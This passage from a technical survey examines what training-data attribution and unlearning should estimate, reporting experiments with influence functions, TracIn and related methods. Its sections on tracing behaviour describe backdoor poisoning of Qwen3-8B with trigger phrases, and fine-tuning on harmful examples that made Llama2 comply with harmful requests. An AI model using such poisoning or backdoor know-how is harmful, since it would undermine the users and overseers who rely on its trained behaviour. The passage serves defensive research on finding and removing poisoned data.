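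One objection to the retraining standard is that nobody can retrain the largest models for every request. Yoon and colleagues reply that retraining can still define the goal, and that researchers who can't do it should name the best available proxy, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the data entered training. They are right about what "unlearning" should mean, but a proxy can be poor evidence. Grosse and colleagues found that different kinds of text influenced their small and large models, so the effect of deleting a document from a small model's training data may not carry over to a large model.

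Another objection is that the retrained model may not be what people want. It may invent an answer because it lacks the fact, or still answer correctly because the same fact appears in other documents. Yoon and colleagues accept both possibilities and treat them as separate problems. Someone who wants the model never to mention a fact, even one in data the company may use, wants a policy on outputs. No form of deletion can guarantee that the model will never mention it.

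Triantafillou and colleagues agree that these are different problems but name them differently. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, given only a few examples of it. The reference for untraining is a model retrained without the forget set. For unlearning in their sense, it is a model retrained without any example of the concept, including those nobody has found. The difference matters for poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave. They cite experiments in which methods built for a complete forget set failed badly when engineers had found only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining without the known examples would also have been the wrong target, since the remaining poison could still produce the bad behaviour.

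### Unlearning as a way to attribute

Unlearning can also stand in for retraining in attribution. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates which group of training images, such as a class or an artistic style, mattered most to a picture from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Retraining without each group in turn would show this, but it takes too much compute when there are many groups. *GUDA* instead unlearns each group from the full model and compares how likely the picture is under the full and unlearned models, using a standard lower bound on the log-probability.

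Their objective has a term that keeps the model's outputs on the retained images close to those of the full model, much like the first term of the PBRF. For each noisy version of a removed image, they train the model to predict the noise as if the image had come from similar retained images, rather than simply raising the loss on the removed group. In its full form, this objective equals the one for training on the retained images alone, so the method aims to match retraining while starting from the existing weights.

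Researchers trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each with a different class left out, and scored 2,048 generated images. The table shows how often each method agreed with retraining on the most influential class. CLIP similarity compares images by their features in a separate pretrained model. DAS, D-TRAK and TRAK combine gradient-based scores for individual images.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Total time |
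|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min |
| GUDA with another unlearning method | 61.9% | 1 h 33 min |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 30 h 30 min |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | reference | 207 h 47 min |

GUDA's lead over DAS is about 20 images, so its main advantage is speed. The ten-point drop with another unlearning method is more informative, because it shows that the scores depend strongly on how well unlearning imitates retraining. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from noise in the reference, which used one retrained model per class.

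They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on 60 artistic styles and tested attribution for 16 of them. GUDA picked the same top style as the reference for 45.6 per cent of images, compared with 33.8 per cent for CLIP similarity and about 6 per cent for random guessing. The reference models were fine-tuned anew from the same pretrained model, so the scores measure the effect of the fine-tuning images but not of similar pictures in the pretraining data.

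Murata and colleagues warn that GUDA is not a substitute for certified deletion. A ranking of groups can stay correct despite moderate errors in the unlearned models, but a person whose data must be deleted needs a guarantee about what remains of it in the model.

### Matching the target to the aim

When someone has a right to have their data removed, or a company used data without a licence, unlearning should target the distribution of models retrained without that data. For linear models with a convex loss, a Newton step plus noise can provably meet this standard. For neural networks the evidence is usually only empirical, and it is most convincing when it compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones on related forget sets. Datamodel matching shows that a local edit can still be used to unlearn, but the edit should aim for an estimate of what the retrained models would output.

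The reference for removing poison or dangerous knowledge is a model trained without any of the relevant data. Often nobody can list that data, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that some general abilities have no natural set of examples to leave out. Engineers then have to test directly whether the model still has the ability, including after attempts to bring it back by fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, it matters little whether an outsider can tell that a particular document was in the training set.

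The local response is the right target when an operator wants to keep its current model and change one output, for instance to stop the model from repeating a false claim. The operator can choose the desired output, which also determines how much to change the loss. But the PBRF's agreement with influence functions is not evidence that such an edit has deleted anything, and the operator shouldn't describe the edit as a deletion to the person who asked for one.

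## Which target serves the search for faulty training data?

Unlearning starts from a list of data to remove, whereas in debugging the engineer knows only that something is wrong with the model or its data and uses attribution to draw up the list. The aim may be to find bad examples, correct one wrong answer, or learn where an unwanted behaviour came from. Researchers judge success differently in each case.

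| Task | Test of success |
|---|---|
| Find mislabelled or corrupted examples | Known labels: how many of the top-ranked examples are faulty. Some researchers also remove them, retrain and measure accuracy |
| Correct one wrong prediction | A change to the existing model: whether that prediction changes and the others stay the same |
| Explain where a behaviour came from | Retraining: whether the behaviour disappears when the model trains without the suspected examples |

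A method can find bad labels without correctly estimating any retraining effect. Yet many researchers evaluate influence estimates by how well they recover corrupted examples because, as Bae and colleagues observe, the estimates match leave-one-out retraining so poorly in neural networks.

### Looking for wrong labels

Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a set of 6,000 handwritten digits and trained a network with two hidden layers on the set. Then they ranked every training image by its self-influence, an estimate of how much removing the image would change the model's loss on it. They simulated an inspector who checks images from the top of the list and corrects the wrong labels. With PBRF scores, the inspector found over 80 per cent of the wrong labels after checking 20 per cent of the images. Influence functions also beat checking in random order, which would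 find about 20 per cent by that point.

For networks of the same design trained on the same digits, the influence estimates were almost unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch. A method can therefore find wrong labels without predicting what retraining would do.

Wei and colleagues used mislabelled data to test a target without any estimator. They flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the examples they were going to leave out, then measured each example's effect by running one more epoch of training. They report the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.995 for film reviews, 0.758 for credit data and 0.627 for census data.

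Further training found flipped labels almost perfectly in the film reviews and only slightly better than chance in the census data. The film reviews were also one of the two datasets where the low-compute gradient formulas matched further training worst. A formula's success at finding wrong labels there is therefore weak evidence that it estimates further training well.

### Why a crude score can pass

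A detection test only requires the faulty examples to rank near the top, and many quantities will put them there. In the earlier example of a mean, the data were 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model's answer was 4. Suppose the 10 is a typing error. The table compares each value's loss, its self-influence from the formula, and the true change in its loss when the mean is computed without that value.

| Value | Loss at 4 | Estimated self-influence | True change after retraining |
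|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 14 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The estimate is half the loss and the true change is seven ninths of it, so all three columns give the same ranking. Sorting the values by loss, without any attribution method, would find the error just as quickly.

The two-weight model shows the opposite problem. Suppose someone entered the second pair's target as 1 when it should have been 0. The trained model has memorised the pair, so the pair's loss and self-influence are both zero and neither reveals the error. Retraining from zero without the pair changes the prediction for its input from 1 to the correct 0, so here the retraining effect is better at detecting the error.

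Whether the local response can reveal a wrong label depends on how completely the model has fitted that label. An engineer looking for label errors may do better with weights from early in training than with the final weights.

### Wrong labels in CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues judged the same rankings both by known labels and by retraining. They randomly changed the labels of 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained an 18-layer ResNet on all 45,000 for 40 epochs. They kept another 5,000 images with verified labels as a trusted set, and ranked the training images by how much each seemed to harm the model's behaviour on that set.

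They compared the gradient dot product at the final weights, TracIn with a checkpoint every ten epochs, and an influence function computed with LiSSA. For each method, they tried measuring the model's behaviour on a trusted image by the loss, the raw score for the correct class, and the margin of that score over the highest-scoring other class. They then removed the top 10 per cent of each ranking, or 4,500 images, retrained from scratch, and averaged the results over three seeds.

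| Method | Behaviour measured | Wrong labels among the removed images | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Loss | 51% | +0.62 |
| Gradient dot product | Raw score | 39% | −0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | Margin | 51% | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 54% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Raw score | 83% | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Margin | 70% | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 65% | +1.40 |
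| LiSSA | Raw score | 49% | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Margin | 78% | +2.21 |
| Random choice | none | 20% | −1.67 |

The choice of behaviour mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing the loss with the raw score tripled TracIn's gain and almost eliminated LiSSA's. LiSSA was therefore the best method when the behaviour was the loss, the usual default, but TracIn was the best when it was the raw score. Because the ranking changed, the experiment can't settle whether a single step, the training path or a new local minimum is the best target for finding wrong labels.

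One reason for the difference is that a trusted image with 99 per cent probability on the correct class contributes only about a fiftieth as much to a loss-based score as one with 50 per cent. The raw score doesn't scale contributions by the model's confidence in this way.

Removing only the top 1 per cent of each ranking, or 450 images, worked less well, and test accuracy fell for every method, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the instability of such a small selection, but there may be another cause. Judging by the known labels, between 81 and 99.5 per cent of the images that the three gradient-based methods selected were mislabelled. LiSSA with the raw score reached 99.5 per cent, and accuracy still fell by 1.6 points after retraining.

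Removing about 448 wrong labels and two correct ones should not make a classifier worse. Removing 450 random images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing 2,250 lowered it by 0.8, so differences of a point or two probably reflect variation between training runs. Li and colleagues retrained once for each of the three seeds. At this scale, checking the removed images against the known labels is a more reliable test than measuring accuracy after retraining, because the benefit of removing the images is smaller than the noise.

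Results on other networks are consistent with the worry about memorised labels. Li and colleagues trained three more architectures for 100 epochs instead of 40 and scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when every mislabelled image comes before every correct one and about 0.2 here for a random order. On MobileNetV2, a small image network, the best average precision from the final weights alone was 0.24, while TracIn with the raw score reached 0.65. On VGG-19 the figures were 0.37 and 0.80. TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network may not yet have fitted the wrong labels. The three networks also differ in design, so longer training may not be the only reason.

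### Which fault a score finds

The behaviour an engineer measures also determines which kind of fault the search finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation followed by an answer. They made 500 of the answers wrong and replaced the explanations for another 500 questions with ones from different questions. Each kind of fault made up a tenth of the data, so ranking the examples at random would give an average precision of about 0.1.

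Rankings based on the model's score for the correct answer, or on its margin over the other choices, found the wrong answers with an average precision between 0.64 and 0.94. Rankings based on the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where the gradient dot product had an average precision of 0.596 with that loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss over the whole response found wrong answers poorly, probably because it averages the few words of the answer with the many words of the explanation.

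Li and colleagues also tested a much simpler score that uses no curvature or checkpoints. It compares the model's internal representations of the training text and the test question, then multiplies their similarity by two signals: how far the model's output was from the training answer, and how the measured behaviour depends on the output. The score found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.984, better than any of the gradient-based methods. Without the two signals, the similarity did no better than chance.

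The winning score isn't designed to predict how the whole model would respond to losing an example, so its success is strong evidence that detection results don't show which target attribution should estimate. The result also shows a weakness of tests with planted faults. Average precision was above 0.97 with representations from the middle layers but only 0.32 with those from the last layer, and an engineer with real data has no labels with which to choose the layer.

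### Correcting one wrong prediction

Koh and Liang proposed correcting a wrong prediction by finding the training examples responsible, fixing them and retraining the model. Schioppa and colleagues found that influence scores fade as training continues, and replaced the retraining with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning on influential examples.

They tried two versions. In one, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and continued training with extra weight on them. In the other, they gave extra weight to the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without changing their labels. As a baseline, they relabelled 50 random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

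The experiments measured how often the prediction became correct within 50 steps, and how many of 50 other predictions stayed the same. On film reviews with BERT, both versions did much better than the baseline. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average and reduced the number of steps by 6 per cent. Giving extra weight to opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54 per cent of them had the label that the test image needed. With two classes, an example that opposes one label usually supports the other, but with ten classes it may support any of the remaining nine.

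The local response is clearly the right target for this task because the engineer takes only a few steps from the current weights. The smaller gain on the ResNet is consistent with this, since Schioppa and colleagues point out that the scores predicted the effect of further training less well there than on BERT.

But a successful correction doesn't show that the 50 examples caused the mistake, or that anything was wrong with them. The procedure relabels them whether or not their original labels were correct. If the model misreads a sarcastic review as positive, the supporting examples may be ordinary positive reviews, and relabeling them as negative changes the prediction by training the model on false labels. The check on 50 other examples could miss this damage because it does not distinguish reviews similar to the corrected one from unrelated ones. Schioppa and colleagues acknowledge this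 limitation. The method edits the model, and the examples it relabels should not be treated as a list of faulty data.

### Rewriting the influential examples

An engineer who wants to correct a general habit, rather than a single prediction, can fine-tune the model again on changed data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests how best to change the data to affect abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. The paper uses 300 such questions to compute influence scores with EK-FAC for the fine-tuning data of four language models with one to seven billion weights.

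They selected the 2.5 per cent of examples scored most helpful and the 2.5 per cent scored most harmful. For one model, the helpful examples included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, where the original response was a refusal. The harmful ones included a question about two pieces of music, where the response was a long answer.

For each set, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model, with the data in the same order, after deleting the examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. The rewrites kept each question but replaced the response with a refusal or, in the opposite version, an answer. As a control, they made the same change to randomly chosen examples.

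Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that did not reliably beat the unmodified run and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the one the scores predicted. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. When the researchers rewrote the examples instead, responses that declined to answer made the models abstain more often, and responses that answered made them abstain less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when the researchers rewrote random examples. They found a similar contrast when the behaviour was refusing unsafe requests.

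This result is awkward for influence functions, which are supposed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. The failure may come from the size of the group, which was 2.5 per cent of the data, or from the length of the run, which was a full fine-tuning run. But an engineer who deletes the examples ranked most harmful needs the scores to hold for a change of that size.

The success of rewriting does not show that the estimate is accurate either, as the researchers caution. The influence score does not include the gradient of the new response. The scores probably work here because they find questions close to the behaviour, where a different response affects the model most. An engineer can use them to find such questions, but should judge the result by repeating the fine-tuning with the rewritten data.

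### Tracing a behaviour to its source

An explanation of where a behaviour came from is a claim about the past, so the natural test is to retrain without the suspected source. Li and colleagues did this for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears. They added 500 poisoned examples to 4,500 harmless ones. Each poisoned example had the trigger phrase in one kind of context and a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the phrase in a different context and a correct answer, so a method could not succeed just by searching for the phrase.

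After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 80.9 per cent of triggered questions. For each method, Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples and repeated the fine-tuning with the same seed. The answer score in the table is the model's raw score for the attacker's answer.

| Examples removed | Poisoned examples found | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.5% | 80.9% |
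| Gradient dot product, answer score | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Similarity of representations | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Removing the examples that TracIn selected with the answer score almost eliminates the attack and hardly changes accuracy on ordinary questions, so its ranking does explain the behaviour. But the relation between the two columns is far from linear. The dot product found twice as many poisoned examples as random choice, yet the results after retraining were almost the same. Removal with the answer margin left a quarter of the poison, which was too little to teach the rule. In the middle rows, the results varied so widely among the three runs that the averages describe none of them well.

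Exact leave-one-out retraining would do badly at this task. Removing about 110 of the 500 poisoned examples lowered the attack's success by only 1.4 points, so the effect of removing one would be far too small to measure. Every poisoned example's leave-one-out score would be mostly noise, even though the 500 together cause the whole behaviour. K and Søgaard's finding that such scores hardly agree between seeds supports this. A cruder score can therefore detect faulty data better than an exact estimate of the retraining effect.

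Finding the poisoned examples again depended on measuring the behaviour they caused. When Li and colleagues included the trigger in the test questions and scored the attacker's answer, TracIn's average precision was 0.872. When they left out the trigger or scored the correct answer, no gradient-based ranking exceeded 0.31.

Searching for the source of a statement differs from both kinds of test. A retrieval test counts a training document as correct if it contains the fact in question, whether or not the model needed that document to learn it. Suppose two documents contain the same fact and either one is enough to teach it. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, like the two copies of the first pair in the two-weight model, so a score that agreed perfectly with retraining would rank both below any document with a small accidental effect. A plain text search would find both. Better agreement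 with retraining therefore does not guarantee better retrieval.

Retrieval by resemblance can select examples that did not cause the error. In the backdoor test, similarity of representations selected twice as many harmless trigger examples as a random choice would. These examples looked like the triggered questions but had not taught the model the wrong answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned a weaker backdoor, the same method had the highest average precision, 0.63 against 0.46 for TracIn with the answer score, though its results varied greatly between runs.

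For a fine-tuned model, an engineer can use any of these scores to list suspect training examples, then remove them as a group, retrain with several seeds, and compare the result with that of removing a random group of the same size. For behaviour that began in pretraining, this check usually takes too much compute, so the influential documents remain unconfirmed candidates.

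## Which target fits fine-tuning and the choice of further data?

Few engineers train a language model from its initial weights. Most take weights pretrained on a huge collection of text and continue training on a much smaller set of examples for their own task. Retraining without one of those examples usually means repeating only this fine-tuning. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, each "retraining" run starts from the pretrained weights of GPT-2, a small language model, and makes three passes through a set of Wikipedia text.

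Such a rerun is a warm start, which brings retraining closer to the local response. Every run starts from the same weights, which removes most of the noise from random initial weights. That was the larger source of noise in the small image models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The run is also short and uses a low learning rate, so the weights stay near the pretrained ones, which reduces the error of a linear formula. Many engineers restrict the movement further with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

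A difference remains, however. The rerun starts from the pretrained weights, while the local response of the fine-tuned model starts from where fine-tuning ended.

### Three questions about one fine-tuned model

Suppose someone pretrains the two-weight model from (0, 0) on two pairs, the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1) with target 2. Pretraining ends at (1, 2). Fine-tuning then uses one new pair, the input (1, 1) with target 4. The model predicts 3 for it, and one step with step size 0.5 raises both weights by 0.5. The fine-tuned weights are (1.5, 2.5), which fit the new pair exactly.

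An engineer wants to know which data explains the prediction for the input (0, 1), which is now 2.5.

| Change | Final weights | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Remove the fine-tuning pair and repeat fine-tuning | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Remove the second pretraining pair and repeat both stages | (2.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| Continue from the present weights, one step on the fine-tuning pair | (1.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
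| Continue from the present weights, one step on the second pretraining pair | (1.5, 2.25) | 2.25 |

The fine-tuning pair raised the prediction by 0.5, but showing it to the model again would have no effect. The second pretraining pair raised the final prediction by 1, but another step on it would lower the prediction by 0.25, because fine-tuning has pushed w₂ above that pair's target. A score that is correct for one of these effects can have the wrong size or sign for another.

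An influence function at the fine-tuned weights gives the fine-tuning pair a score of zero because the pair's gradient there is zero. The formula can therefore fail on examples the model has already fitted, even after a short run. The gradient at the pretrained weights correctly predicts that a step of one half on the pair raises w₂ by 0.5, as fine-tuning did.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

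Many questions about a fine-tuned model are about pretraining. If a few fine-tuning examples teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, rerunning fine-tuning without them shows that they changed its willingness to answer, but the knowledge in the answers probably came from pretraining.

A method that attributes a fine-tuned model's output to a pretraining document has to follow the document's effect through fine-tuning. In the two-weight model, lowering the pretrained w₂ by 1 lowers the fine-tuned w₂ by 0.5, because fine-tuning reverses half of the decrease. Removing the second pretraining pair lowers the pretrained w₂ by 2, so the fine-tuned w₂ falls by 1.

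Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derived an influence function that estimates how pretraining data affect a fine-tuned model's predictions, whether fine-tuning updates the pretrained part of the network or leaves it fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends this method to models with billions of weights and applies it to dolly-v2-3b, a model tuned to follow instructions. To save computation, it scores only pretraining documents that resemble the query in meaning, so it may miss documents that shaped the answer without resembling the question. SOURCE handles separate stages by dividing training into segments.

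These formulas still depend on the local response at the end of pretraining. In the example, the second pretraining pair has a zero gradient at (1, 2), so a multi-stage influence function would score it zero even though its true effect is 1.

Checking pretraining scores by retraining is possible only for small models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models like GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with controlled splits of the data. The examples that three common methods ranked highest were relevant on average to the grammar or fact in question, but they did not always contain it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores for a model with 67 million weights against 270 models trained with different groups of data removed.

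### A negative result for language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that influence functions mostly fail on fine-tuned models, although fine-tuning should be the easier case. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, the best-known test of this, they fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA and compared the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf with representation similarity.

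One task used a mixture of 20 harmful requests, with answers, and harmless instructions. Llama2 complied with 0.48 per cent of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on the mixture. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the behaviour, so a good attribution method should rank them highly. The other tasks were to match test questions to training examples of the same class and to find poisoned examples with the same trigger phrase as the test prompt.

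This table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, for Llama2:

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 80 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion of a sentence | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
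| Type of sentence transformation | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random choice would be right 8 per cent of the time. The dot product and LiSSA did far worse, which suggests that a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first in almost every list. Representation similarity was less accurate further down its ranking. Its top 20 in the same mixture contained only about half of the harmful examples for Llama2 and 16 per cent for Mistral.

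The evidence is strongest for the harmful data, because the fine-tuning runs show the effect of those examples as a group. It is weaker for the class tasks, because a model can learn how to answer an emotion question from examples of any emotion. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on only the top-ranked examples. For emotions and sentence transformations, examples chosen by representation similarity gave better accuracy than those chosen by influence functions, and for arithmetic all the methods did equally well. But they did not remove single examples and repeat the fine-tuning, so their results do not show how well influence scores predict the result of a rerun.

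### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence. On approximation, they prove that when the Hessian has low rank, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². The curvature would then hardly matter, and the influence function would reduce to a dot product. Consistent with this, LiSSA and the dot product gave nearly identical results.

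Low rank is not enough for the proof, though. In a direction with curvature 1 and damping 0.1, the damped inverse is 0.91, while 1/λ is 10. The two values are close only where the curvature is much smaller than the damping. Low rank means that most directions have no curvature, but the training gradients do not point in those directions if the curvature comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix of the same examples. The similar results might also come from stopping LiSSA too early, since its first few updates give roughly a multiple of the plain gradient.

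In their convergence tests, influence scores stayed poor and unstable as fine-tuning progressed, while representation similarity did well throughout. We would expect this from the two-weight example if the model fits its fine-tuning data and the gradients shrink.

They object to the definition because influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama2's weights by a distance of 0.13, but harmless fine-tuning changed its compliance with harmful requests by 0.24 points, while harmful fine-tuning changed it by 90.71 points.

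These figures support the idea that fine-tuning can change behaviour drastically without moving the weights far. But an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length, so the figures do not show that the definition is wrong. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.5) raises the prediction for the input (1, 1) by 1, while moving the same distance to (1.5, 1.5) leaves it unchanged. The formula distinguishes these cases because it multiplies the weight change by the gradient of the output. A more plausible worry is that a small movement in a sensitive direction changes behaviour too abruptly for a linear approximation to predict.

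### Replies and conflicting benchmarks

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, attribute part of the failure to averaging scores across layers, the default in a standard program, because one layer with large values can outweigh all the others. Suppose one training example scores 10, −1 and −1 in three layers and another scores 1, 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, but the second scores higher in two of the three layers. Vitel and Chhabra propose adding up ranks or votes instead, and using the middle attention layers.

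Researchers planted noise in eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, the largest with seven billion weights. They then removed the 30 per cent of examples that looked most harmful and fine-tuned again, with ten seeds for each setting. Combining scores by ranking or voting often gave better accuracy than averaging them, and the middle attention layers gave better scores than the first layers, which an earlier study had recommended. This is good evidence that implementation choices matter for filtering.

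The improvement is in detecting bad data and does not make influence functions better at predicting the result of a rerun. To first order, the predicted change in the loss is the sum of the contributions from all the layers. A vote count does not estimate that change, even if it finds more bad data. The CIFAR-10 experiments likewise showed that a score can be good for detection without estimating any retraining effect.

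Other benchmarks do not settle which method is best. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language-model attribution, representation similarity can beat gradient methods that need more compute, but the ranking depends on the task. In its test with harmful data, representation similarity beat every gradient method on a Llama model with one billion weights but lost to LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, on a Pythia model of about the same size. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a keyword search that ignores the model, also beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

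### Scores from before fine-tuning

If a fine-tuned model has already fitted its examples, it may be better to compute their gradients at the weights from before fine-tuning. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested this, though its aim was to save training compute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,656 blocks of Wikipedia text, then computed one set of TRAK scores with the original GPT-2 and another with the fine-tuned model.

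The LDS, computed from repeated fine-tuning runs, was 0.182 for scores from the original weights and 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned ones. The gap is too small to favour either, but the original model's scores were no worse even though it had never trained on these blocks. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on only the 60 per cent of blocks with the highest scores. Selecting blocks by either set of scores gave a lower evaluation loss than random selection, by about the same amount. Since the scores and the final test used the same evaluation text, the advantage over random selection may be smaller on new text.

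The result makes sense if we treat a fine-tuning rerun as a local response of the pretrained model. The gradient at the start of fine-tuning, before the model has learned an example, shows which way that example will push the model.

Neither score was accurate in absolute terms, and even a short rerun is hard for some methods to predict. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 language models on random halves of a dataset, and their Bayesian scores reached an LDS of only 0.11 after a wide search for good settings. Ilyas and Engstrom made near-perfect predictions for Gemma-2B, but they had to follow every step of the run. A score from one checkpoint is therefore only a rough substitute for a rerun, though it is good enough to shortlist examples for a rerun.

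Researchers can also use the local response instead of reruns to compare attribution methods. To compute the tail-patch score, they train the finished model for one step on the examples that a method ranks highest for a given output, then measure how much more likely the output becomes. *LoRIF* (2026) found a nearly linear relationship in which methods with a higher tail-patch score also had a higher LDS, and it recommends the tail-patch score for models that are too large to retrain. Because representation similarity did not fit this pattern and was the best method in the tests by Li and colleagues, researchers should not rely on the tail-patch score alone to compare it with gradient methods.

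### The past and the next step

Choosing further data is a different problem, because the engineer wants to know what will help the model from now on. For a single small step, the local response is the exact target, and the gradient dot product estimates it. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) uses this score, as LESS does, but sums it over snapshots from the whole run, as TracIn does. The sum measures how much an example has helped so far, while the score at the latest snapshot estimates whether it would help now. In the two-weight example, the fine-tuning pair has a summed effect of 0.5 on the prediction for (0, 1), but its latest score is zero.

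*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on how the most useful data changes during training. The researchers sorted data into numbered bins by how early a reference model learned it. They then resumed training at three checkpoints and, each time, moved 10 percentage points of sampling probability from data learned early to one of the bins. The most helpful bins were 25–30 when training resumed a quarter of the way through, 50–60 at the halfway point and 70–90 at three quarters. Data that the model had learned long before, or was not yet ready to learn, gave little short-term benefit.

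The experiment measures only immediate gains, so it could miss data that does nothing now but prepares the model for something later. It is still direct evidence that an example's usefulness depends on when the model sees it.

Matlin and colleagues build a general argument on this point. They define the value of a change to the data, a, as

Δ(a | θ, w, B)

the change in a chosen metric when training continues from checkpoint θ with data mixture w and remaining training budget B. An influence score for the past leaves out at least the remaining budget. This omission can matter a great deal. They cite runs on limited pools of web text, with models of up to nine billion weights, in which filtered data was better at first but unfiltered data overtook it once the model had repeated the filtered text too often.

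"Retraining from Scratch or Local Response: What Training-Data Attribution Should Estimate" concludes that the examples with the most influence on a model so far need not be the ones to train on next. It is a position paper with no new experiments, so it relies on argument and other researchers' results. Its main example is an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a model less toxic. They trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most encouraged toxic output. Dropping the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

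Scores for individual tokens worked much better. Coalson and colleagues penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion weights. The first result is a reason not to use document scores directly as a deletion list. The second shows that attribution from a small model can guide the training of a larger one. But both models trained on the same text, so it is unclear whether this would work on new data. A simple toxicity classifier might also have done as well with less compute.

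Matlin and colleagues propose a test of both. Researchers would pretrain a model on ten billion tokens, use attribution to find a property that helpful documents share, and build a filter from that property. They would then use the filter to select data from a separate pool and train a new model with a billion weights from scratch on it. For comparison, they would train other models using simpler filters, and use the compute saved on attribution for extra training or for tuning the data mixture. They would run each method with at least three seeds. If the attribution-based filter failed to win for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

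Nobody has reported the results of this test, and it would compare ways of choosing data rather than targets for attribution. It is still a sensible standard for decisions about a long training run, and a one-step score cannot meet it alone. For a short run, an engineer can check the choice directly by training the current model on each candidate dataset for the planned number of steps. Wei and colleagues suggest a related extension, applying further training to data the model has never seen, but leave it to future work.
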